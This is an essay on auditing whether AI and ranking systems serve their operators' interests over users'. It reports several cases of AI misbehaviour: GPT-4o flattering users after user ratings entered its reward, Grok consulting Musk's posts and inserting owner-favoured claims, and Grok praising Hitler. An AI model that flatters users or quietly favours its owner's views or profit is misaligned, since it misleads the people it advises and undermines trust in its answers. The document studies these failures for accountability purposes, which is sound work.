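Gabriel and Ghazavi suggest that asking whether an AI system is compassionate means asking what it would do across many different circumstances. Favouring an interest is a disposition of the same kind, so a single recommendation can't establish it. The counterfactual test holds an option's worth to the user fixed, changes only who profits from it, and measures the change in how often the system recommends it. For an option X, the result is a difference between two probabilities:

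Δ = P(system recommends X | operator profits from X) − P(system recommends X | operator does not profit from X)

X must be worth the same to the user in both terms. A Δ of zero means the operator's profit does not affect how often the system recommends X in the situations tested.

Suppose a travel agency's chatbot chooses between two hotels, the Harbour and the Station, with the same price, location and guest rating. The chatbot is told that the Harbour pays a 10% commission, which goes to the agency in half of the test conversations and to an unrelated agency in the other half. This is a better comparison than removing the commission, because the chatbot might treat any commission as a sign of a good or bad hotel.

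The auditor runs 200 conversations of each type. The chatbot recommends the Harbour in 124 of them when its own operator profits and in 96 when the other agency does, so

Δ = 124/200 − 96/200 = 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14

Chance alone would produce some difference. The standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.48 × 0.52/200), or about 0.05, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.04 to 0.24. The agency's profit very probably matters, but the auditor can't say precisely how much. With 50 conversations of each type and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.33, and the auditor couldn't rule out that profit has no effect.

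The 62% would be poor evidence without the second number. A chatbot that recommended the Harbour 90% of the time only because it comes first in the list would still have a Δ of zero.

### Profit with and without a cost to the user

A commission does a traveller no harm if the hotel that pays it is also the best one. An auditor who just counted recommendations of profitable options would penalise a shop whose best products happen to have the highest margins. To separate the two situations, the auditor can repeat the test with a Harbour that is worse than the Station by different amounts. The results might look like this:

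| Harbour's guest rating is lower by | Recommended when the operator profits | Recommended when another agency profits | Δ | Average loss per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.5 points | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 points |
| 1.5 points | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.015 points |

The traveller's loss is the gap in rating multiplied by Δ. When the hotels are equally good, the agency's interest affects the recommendation but the traveller loses nothing, although the Station loses bookings. When the Harbour is half a point worse, the agency's and traveller's interests conflict, and the chatbot often favours the agency. At a gap of 1.5 points the effect almost disappears. An auditor who tested only equal hotels would therefore find an encoded interest but no harm to travellers, and one who tested only very unequal hotels would find almost no effect.

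The shop's ranker behaves similarly, since a small λ reorders only products that are close in value. An auditor who can control the margins and knows the user values can estimate λ without seeing the code, by finding the gap in value at which the order changes.

Those conditions are hard to meet, because outsiders rarely control who earns what from a deployed system. They can compare recommendations before and after a partnership begins, but prices and quality may change at the same time.

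A Δ of zero can also mislead, because changing who profits reveals an interest only if the change reaches the part of the system that encodes it. If a shopping assistant learned from checkout ratings to push every sale, changing a line about commissions would have no effect. The auditor would have to change the training signal instead.

### Health-care cost as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined commercial software used in American hospitals to select patients with complex conditions for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans each year. The researchers had the software's inputs, scores and objective, along with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

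The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above this threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the group above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

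The software did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several likely reasons, including barriers to care, doctors' perceptions of Black patients and those patients' lower trust in the health system. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs later averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An audit that checked only how accurately the software predicted cost would have found little wrong.

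To find out whether the choice of target caused the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The change made the models worse at finding expensive patients, but not by much. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs with the cost target and 12.1% with the chronic conditions target. Because only the target differed, this is strong evidence about the cause of the disparity.

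Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

It is less clear that the cost target encoded a commercial interest. The programme existed partly to save money, and predicting cost fits the interests of whoever pays for care. But Obermeyer and colleagues considered the choice reasonable, and costs are easy to measure from insurance claims. They noted that the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so a payer who wanted only to save money might have done better to predict avoidable costs. The study therefore shows that a proxy replaced need, and it shows who lost out, but it does not show that anyone chose the proxy for gain.

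The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The published study did not name the software, but New York's financial and health regulators identified it as Impact Pro and wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive about it on 25 October 2019. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reported that they told the company to either show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the largest health insurers declined to comment on the findings.

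### Five standards to judge against

Any verdict on an objective depends on what the auditor compares the system with. The hospital software, for example, looked fair to anyone who compared its scores with costs, but unfair when the comparison was with illness.

The user's interest is the most direct standard, since a conflict of interest is by definition a loss to the user. This standard fails when nobody agrees on how to measure that interest. A buyer may rate a product highly at the checkout and regret it a month later. It can also be unclear who the user is. Hospitals used the risk scores, but the results affected patients. Because places in the programme were limited, helping one patient could also mean turning away another.

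An auditor can avoid choosing a measure by holding developers to their own stated aim, as in immanent critique. This approach works for the hospital software, which was supposed to predict complex health needs, but the manufacturer could have pointed to the programme's other aim of reducing costs. Developers can also write an aim they are sure to meet. A shop that promises to rank products by "a mix of suitability and business factors" keeps its promise at any value of λ.

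Auditors can compare a system with other developers' systems when there is no accepted right answer, as with many political questions. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, use this comparison to look for company-specific behaviour in chatbots such as DeepSeek's and Meta's. They aim to detect only behaviour unique to the chatbot under audit, and they don't assume that the others are unbiased.

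This method therefore cannot detect an interest that all developers share. The cost target, for example, was standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used risk algorithms, including the one in the study, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Comparing the study's algorithm with the other nine would probably have shown nothing unusual. Peer comparison can also flag the wrong company, since the only shop that ignores margins would stand out.

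An auditor gets better evidence of cause by comparing a system with a version that lacks the suspected layer. The auditor can set λ to zero, remove a system prompt or, like Obermeyer and colleagues, retrain a model on a different target. This requires enough access to change the system, and the auditor has to remove as little as possible. Deleting a whole system prompt may remove safety instructions along with the commission clause, and the loss of either could explain a change in behaviour. The comparison also doesn't test the layers that remain. If an assistant learned to push sales in training, it will do so with or without the prompt, and the two versions will behave almost identically.

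Unlike the other standards, a legal duty is one a company can be forced to meet. Showing a breach may not require proof of intent. The New York regulators called the software's results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

Legal cases often end without a finding about what a system optimised. In 2021, UnitedHealth agreed to pay about $15.7 million to settle accusations by the US Department of Labor and New York's attorney general that it limited mental health and addiction treatment more strictly than treatment for physical conditions. The company agreed to stop using certain algorithms but did not admit liability, according to Insurance Journal's *UnitedHealth Pays Restitution, Fine to Settle Charges It Illegally Denied Coverage* (2021).

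The law also leaves auditors to choose a measure. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, later state guidance requires insurers to check that their AI systems do not unfairly discriminate between "similarly situated individuals", and to look for a less biased alternative if one group is disproportionately affected. Black and White patients with the same risk score had similar costs but were not equally ill, so whether they were similarly situated depends on which of the two is measured. A rule against discrimination between groups doesn't help the shop's customers if the margin term makes all of them equally worse off.

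## Reading the published objective

Companies publish documents that describe what their systems are for. The company decides what goes into them, so a flattering statement is weak evidence. An unflattering statement, such as one that the system should protect the company's reputation, is stronger evidence because the company has little reason to invent it.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document that would tell an auditor more than companies usually publish. A Reward Report describes what a system optimises and why, and the system's designers revise the report as the system changes. Model cards, an older format, describe a trained model but leave out why the designers chose its objective and what would make them change it.

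A Reward Report has six parts. For the shop's ranker they would contain roughly this:

1. System details: the shop's name, a contact, and the dates during which λ = 0.05 was in force.
2. Optimization intent: the purpose of the ranker, the metrics in its reward, and any other metrics the shop uses to tune it. The shop also lists what it monitors but keeps out of the reward, and known cases of similar systems exploiting their rewards.
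3. Institutional interface: the people and organisations the ranker affects, and how a customer or supplier can contest a ranking.
4. Implementation: how the shop measures user value, where its data come from, whether the sample is biased, and how it decided the scaling between the terms of the reward.
5. Evaluation: test results, if possible including the ranker's behaviour under a different specification, such as λ = 0.
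6. System maintenance: how often the shop will revise the report, which events would force an early revision, and a log of changes with the reasons for them.

An honest answer to the fourth part would reveal λ, and an honest answer to the question about biased samples would reveal that a shop collects ratings only at the checkout. The second part covers a company that keeps conversation length out of the reward but uses it to choose between versions. The third part is weaker because Gilbert and colleagues ask there which interests are involved "beyond the designer", so the shop never has to state what it gains.

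Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that Meta put online in August 2022. Users could flag replies that were biased, inappropriate or out of context, and Meta planned to use this feedback in later updates. The researchers worked from Meta's public documents and corresponded with the team that built the chatbot. In their report, they ask which metrics Meta used to judge performance (they suggest conversation length as one), how often it would retrain the model, what outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. An auditor would want all of these answers, but outside researchers can only record what the company tells them.

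No company appears to have adopted Reward Reports for its own products. The researchers wrote the examples themselves, covering BlenderBot 3, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic control project. In an earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues wanted the reports to be part of outside oversight in safety-critical fields, so that third parties could audit design choices and people could challenge them in court. Unless reports are required, a shop that explained how it chose λ would give its critics evidence and its competitors information, and get little in return.

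### The Model Spec on OpenAI's interests

OpenAI's Model Spec consists mainly of rules for its models, but its introduction sets out the company's goals. The October 2025 version lists three: to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm" (OpenAI, 2025). The third is an openly stated company interest. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and mentions no change to the goals in its *Model Release Notes* entries for those updates.

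In September 2025, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the section commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This promise is substantial, since a shop that made it about its ranker would have to set λ to zero. But the word "non-beneficial" weakens the commitment on engagement, because OpenAI decides which extra time benefits the user.

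The goal of avoiding reputational harm is in tension with this promise. OpenAI says the introduction should help settle how to apply ambiguous rules, though it is not a direct instruction to the model. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how serious a lawsuit against OpenAI is. The rules on objectivity favour a straight answer, but they can't specify exactly how much weight each side's arguments deserve. If the introduction settles such cases, the company's reputation works like a small λ in the shop's ranker.

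The Spec also leaves room for the interests of operators, whom OpenAI calls developers. Their instructions outrank the user's, and an explicit instruction can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI gives operators this freedom because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose customers to competitors. Competition may discourage restrictions that people notice, but a traveller who can't see the commission clause in a travel agency's system prompt has no reason to switch to another agency. Operators must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, but OpenAI only encourages them to follow the transparency commitments it makes for ChatGPT.

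### Anthropic's constitution

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution explains the company's reasoning at greater length and contains fewer fixed rules. Anthropic writes that Claude is central to its commercial success, which it considers necessary for its mission because the income pays for research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms, but that it doesn't want Claude to value this success for its own sake. It wants people to return to Claude for the same reason they return to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion.

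Anthropic wants Claude to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm that its behaviour could cause the company. Beyond that, Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, and should help with a critical news story about Anthropic as it would with one about any other company.

These two instructions are easy to separate when the harm comes from misconduct, such as abusing a customer, but harder when it comes from candour. If a reporter prints Claude's blunt assessment of Anthropic's safety record, Claude has informed someone but also harmed the company's reputation. The constitution favours candour in this case. Training may not separate the cases as clearly, and a model that learns to avoid harming the company through misconduct may also become more cautious about criticising it.

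Anthropic also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI under less commercial pressure. An auditor can cite this as evidence that the pressure exists, but not as evidence of whether or where the pressure affected Claude.

### xAI's prompts and the Grok episodes

A system prompt is part of the running product, unlike a statement of values, which is several steps removed from it. Elon Musk's company xAI has published prompts for its chatbot Grok on GitHub since two embarrassing episodes in 2025.

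In February, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok started mentioning claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. Musk had often raised the subject. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and tighten its review of changes.

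A third episode followed in July, soon after the release of Grok 4. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Grok sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before it answered. The programmer Simon Willison examined the system prompt and found no instruction to do this. He suspected that Grok was drawing on information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. The company gave a similar explanation and added an instruction to the system prompt for Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

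In all three cases, the favoured interest was the owner's reputation or opinions. Favouring it brought no obvious profit, and a chatbot that defers to its owner may even put customers off. An auditor who looked only for commissions and margins would have missed these cases.

An auditor could have found the February instruction by reading the prompt, but not the searches for Musk's posts, which came from something the model had learned or inferred. The correction xAI later published is more informative, because a company that forbids a specific behaviour in a prompt has probably seen it happen.

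xAI's published prompts leave out Grok's training data, its reward and much of the software around the model. That software can matter. Also in July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI blamed a code change that had brought outdated instructions back into use. Readers of a published prompt can't confirm that the running chatbot receives that text and nothing else.

### X's ranking code

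Twitter, as X was then called, released much of the code behind its recommended feed in March 2023. The main ranking step predicts how likely a user is to take various actions on a post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. It then combines the predictions:

score = sum over actions of [ weight of the action × probability that the user takes it ]

Twitter's formula rewards reactions to a post but gives reports a negative weight. It has no separate term for whether the user is glad to have seen the post. Twitter published the weights in the documentation but withheld the training data, the trained models and the code that recommends ads.

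In January 2026, xAI, which had bought X, released code for a newer version. The formula has the same form, and the predicted actions include dwelling on a post, but the release left out the values of the weights. Without them, a reader can't tell which actions count most in the ranking. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 4% and 3%. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of w, the scores are 0.10 + 0.01w for A and 0.04 + 0.03w for B. The ranker puts A first if w is less than 3, and B, which is more likely to draw a reply, if w is greater than 3.

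The 2023 code also contained labels that marked whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat, a Republican or a "power user". A Twitter engineer said the company used them only to collect statistics, and Twitter soon removed them. The explanation may well be true, and counting posts doesn't in itself move them up the feed. But managers could still favour Musk, without giving him any weight in the formula, by rejecting every new version that lowers the count for his posts. The released code doesn't show whether they did this.

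### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the company's principles in January, about three weeks before it began testing ads on its free and cheapest plans. Its central promise is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also promised to label ads and keep them separate from answers, to keep conversations private from advertisers, and to put user trust and experience ahead of revenue. It stated without qualification that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, a stronger claim than its description of the Model Spec's commitment.

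In ChatGPT, one system writes the answer and another chooses the ad. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads. OpenAI promises that the choice of ads has no effect on the answers.

OpenAI made a separate commitment about where ads may appear and loosened it within months. The table is based on the original announcements and the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies*.

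| 2026 | Rule or change |
|---|---|
| January, February | During the test, no ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" |
| April | OpenAI stops blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice |
| July | OpenAI specifies which health and financial products approved advertisers may promote |
| August | OpenAI allows ads for legal services in the United States |
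| September | OpenAI clarifies that it may decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
| November | OpenAI gives more detail on the existing placement rules |

Ads still cannot appear in conversations about politics, a user's sensitive health condition or emotional distress. The April change still contradicts part of the February announcement, because OpenAI was then calling the programme a pilot. Search Engine Journal noted in August that the announcement kept its original wording, even though OpenAI had just updated the page to add new countries.

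Search Engine Journal also reported a count by SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software. In July, SE Ranking entered 50,006 commercial prompts and found ads on 25.94% of them, and on 28.69% of those it classed as healthcare. SE Ranking didn't publish the prompts, and a question about buying a health product is different from a conversation about an illness, so the count doesn't show that OpenAI broke its current rules. It does show that someone who relied on the February announcement would be misinformed.

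Under the September clause, a rival AI company may be unable to advertise in ChatGPT. Owners of airline reservation systems had a similar power in the 1980s, when they could push competitors' flights down the list. The clause is compatible with the promise about answers because it affects only the choice of ads.

Advertising could also shape ChatGPT without ads changing any particular answer. Suppose users rate two candidate versions equally, but 10% of conversations with the first version turn to something a person could buy, and 11% with the second. If ads appear in a quarter of those conversations, they appear in 2.5% of all conversations with the first version and 2.75% with the second, which is a tenth more. If OpenAI released the second version for that reason, advertising would have shaped the model. But every answer would be the same with the ads switched off, so outside tests that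 compare answers with and without ads would not detect the influence.

OpenAI has not said that it does this, and its principle of putting user experience ahead of revenue is evidence against it. But the company has a financial reason to do it. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reported an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for the year, and a new privacy policy under which OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers. A company can measure sales much more precisely than whether an answer was good for someone.

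In March, OpenAI said that the pilot had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures. Users who can't detect an influence on answers also have no reason to lose trust because of it. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that regulators require independent audits of AI advertising and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align models. Separate teams would make direct influence less likely, but executives above both teams could still choose model versions based on their advertising income.

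### What a published aim proves

A published aim shows what a company was willing to state in public. Critics can then judge the company by its own stated aim, a method the Frankfurt School practised as immanent critique. The aim can also have legal force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken promise to consumers as a deceptive practice.

The published text may be incomplete. OpenAI writes that the public Model Spec "may not include every detail" but is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends. Such a document could still omit something important. For example, an unpublished rule to prefer certain newspapers when several report the same story might benefit those newspapers without contradicting the public text. A published text may also cover only some of a company's models. Anthropic says that its constitution applies to its general-access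 models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* worries that a company could follow its public document in its products while giving a more powerful internal model different aims.

Training may not follow the text either. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so a mismatch can mean that training has not caught up. OpenAI gives three other reasons: training can teach something unintended, it can't cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. If ChatGPT began pushing users towards a paid plan, the cause could be any of these or a reward for sales that OpenAI had never disclosed, and an auditor could not tell which from the Spec alone.

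Behaviour is easier to check than intentions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test suite for measuring how well its models follow the Spec. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, and notes that part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. Tests like these can catch a model that flatters users or refuses harmless requests. They are less useful for checking the promise about revenue, which OpenAI classes among commitments that go beyond "directly measurable model behavior". That promise concerns what the company intends when it trains and releases models, and the evidence for it is in reward specifications, launch decisions and other records that companies rarely mean to publish.

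## What internal records show

Reward specifications and launch decisions usually become public against a company's wishes, when an employee leaks files, a court orders the company to hand them over, or a product fails so visibly that the company has to explain itself. These records show how commercial aims entered several large systems, though seldom as directly as through the shop's λ. The table lists four ways the shop could favour its own profit and the record each would leave.

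| How profit enters | What the shop does | Where an auditor would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Adds λ × margin to each item's score | Ranking code |
| Proxy | Adds a bonus for items from its own warehouse, which tend to earn more | Code for the bonus, test results for the reason behind it |
| Constraint | Lets staff remove bad products only until lost sales reach 1% of revenue | Budgets and planning documents |
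| Launch test | Releases a new ranker only if total margin holds up | Test results and notes of launch meetings |

### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. He said the change would be good for people's well-being and that he expected it to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on internal memos and training videos that gave another reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

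Facebook measured MSI in points. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. One BuzzFeed post about white people drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If half of those comments counted as significant, they earned the same number of points as 240,000 likes before the multipliers.

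According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook gave reactions, including "angry", more points than likes because it took them as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reported that Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the "angry" reaction on posts they disliked. Doing so gave the post five times as many points as a like.

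The points were weights that people at Facebook set by hand, and the company also used the total as a product metric. No points were assigned to profit itself, but comments and shares served as a proxy because Facebook regarded them as a sign of how healthy its business was. Nearly all of its revenue came from advertising. In tests in August 2018, time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved.

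A memo from April 2020 describes a conflict between this metric and efforts to reduce false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, had proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already removed the boost for civic and health information after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. By Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but said, "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is better evidence of Facebook's objective than the points are, because it records which aim took priority.

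Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, replied that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. That may be true, but it doesn't address the narrower charge that the formula rewarded divisive posts. The evidence of wider political harm is weaker. For example, one Polish party's staff estimated that the change had taken their posts from 50% to 80% negative, but a party has a reason to blame Facebook for its own tone.

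### Amazon's search tests

The Wall Street Journal's *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* (2019) reported that Amazon, under pressure from its retail division, had adjusted its product search to favour items that earned it more. According to the Journal, engineers tested changes to the search system for their effect on profitability, using variables that stood in for profit. Gizmodo Australia, summarising the article, wrote that Amazon's lawyers feared trouble with antitrust regulators and that the search team thought the change put profit ahead of customers.

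The shop's ranker shows why a proxy like this is hard to detect. Suppose the shop sets λ to zero and adds a bonus of 0.15 for items from its own warehouse. Item B comes from that warehouse and item A doesn't, so B scores 0.85 and A scores 0.80. An auditor who cuts B's margin from 4 to 1 will see no change in the ranking, because margin isn't in the formula. The auditor can find the connection with profit in the shop's test results, which show what other bonuses the shop tried and why it kept this one.

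Amazon disputed the Journal's report. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Land, it said it had not changed its ranking criteria to include profitability, which was "just one metric" it considered and not a key driver of what customers saw. WARC, a marketing research service, reported that Amazon also said profitability has no weight in the search algorithm. Both claims about the algorithm could be true even if the Journal was right, because Amazon could have used a proxy for profit instead of profit itself. The claim about key drivers is a broader denial. The evidence for a hidden profit test at Amazon is weaker than the evidence against Facebook, because the Journal relied on people familiar with the Amazon project, while reporters had the Facebook memos.

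### Meta's limit on lost revenue

Meta, Facebook's parent company, sells ads through an automated auction and uses software to estimate whether an advertiser is a fraud. In November 2025, Reuters described internal documents about this system in the first of several articles, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

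A document from February 2025 said that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of the year. That came to about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and noted that the limit also covered honest ads blocked by mistake. In effect, the team's objective was to

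remove as many scam ads as possible, subject to lost revenue ≤ 0.0015 × total revenue

Another document put Meta's income from scam ads with a higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. The limit was about 4% of that sum, so a team that kept to it would have had to stop long before it had removed all the scams.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give some support to his account. The company planned to reduce banned ads' share of revenue from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would have been difficult if every enforcement team had had such a tight limit. But the manager's instruction to be cautious suggests this team treated the figure as more than a forecast.

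Meta's rule for banning advertisers also implies a judgement about how bad a mistaken ban is compared with a missed fraud. The company banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. At 95%, an advertiser is 19 times as likely to be fraudulent as honest. A company choosing only between banning an advertiser and doing nothing would therefore set the threshold there if it considered a mistaken ban 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudulent advertiser active.

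Meta's third option was to charge likely scammers more in the auction. The higher price lowers the implied ratio by driving some of them away. Meta also earned more from each scam ad it still sold. Stone said the purpose was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, but he gave no figures. If so, Meta accepted some loss of income to reduce fraud.

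The documents about China, where Meta sold more than $18 billion of ads in 2024, show a similar limit. A special team cut banned ads' share of that revenue from 19% to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. When a staff member asked in May 2025 whether Meta would punish large agencies whose accounts had run banned ads, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high." Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure.

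Meta also changed what outsiders could see in its public Ad Library. Japanese regulators were searching the library for scams, so staff ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone pointed out that the ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms, which benefits users. But anyone who judged Meta by those searches would have underestimated how many scam ads it had.

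### User ratings in the GPT-4o update

Within days of releasing an update that made ChatGPT more flattering, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer post-mortem, OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

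A signal can lose influence in this way even if nobody alters it. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the answers tie when

0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

which gives w = 1/3. Training favours the candid answer below that value and the flattering one above it. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

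The same preference for pleasing answers also helped get the update approved for launch. Users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no formal test for flattery. It released the update because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call". OpenAI has since promised to let concerns like the testers' block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

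The post-mortem doesn't report what the A/B test showed about usage. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that users of the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. Users also preferred HH's answers, so OpenAI might have released it even without the better return rate.

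OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. A study by OpenAI and MIT gives some reason to doubt this, though it is a reasonable assumption about most tools. Among 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, since people who were already lonely may have used it more.

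In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal doesn't break the Model Spec's promise about time on site, then a month old, because a person can visit every day without staying long. But someone who read only the promise wouldn't have known that OpenAI was trying to increase another measure of engagement.

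### What the social-media trials revealed

In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before trial. This process, called discovery, can serve as an audit of a company's objectives. The plaintiffs' lawyers request records on a subject such as how long users spend on a product, look for the ones that support their claim, and ask executives to explain them. Few other auditors can compel a chief executive to answer questions about a planning document. The public sees what the lawyers file or show in court, unless a judge seals it.

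Thousands of plaintiffs have sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, claiming that they designed their platforms to be addictive, which the companies deny. At the first trial, in Los Angeles in February 2026, lawyers showed Zuckerberg a 2022 list of "milestones" for Instagram. *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026) reported that the list projected average time spent would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg denied that milestones were goals, telling the court, "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see."

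The difference between a target and a forecast matters because a forecast doesn't make anyone change a product. Earlier emails are less ambiguous. Eastern Eye's *Zuckerberg denies targeting teens* reported that in 2014 and 2015 Zuckerberg set targets for double-digit percentage increases in time spent. WSOC-TV's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg says in deposition that he resisted censoring platforms* reported that he agreed, in a deposition for a New Mexico case, that time spent had been a major goal but said Meta had focused on other metrics since 2017. To test that claim against the 2022 list, an auditor would need to know whether staff reviews or launch decisions depended on reaching 46 minutes.

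The lawsuits also revealed that Facebook employees proposed a public audit in 2018 of features that might encourage compulsive use, but the audit never took place (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*). The employees suggested inviting outside experts, including Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist. Some employees worried that he might recommend changes that Facebook's product teams would refuse to make. Meta says it did other research, which led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers.

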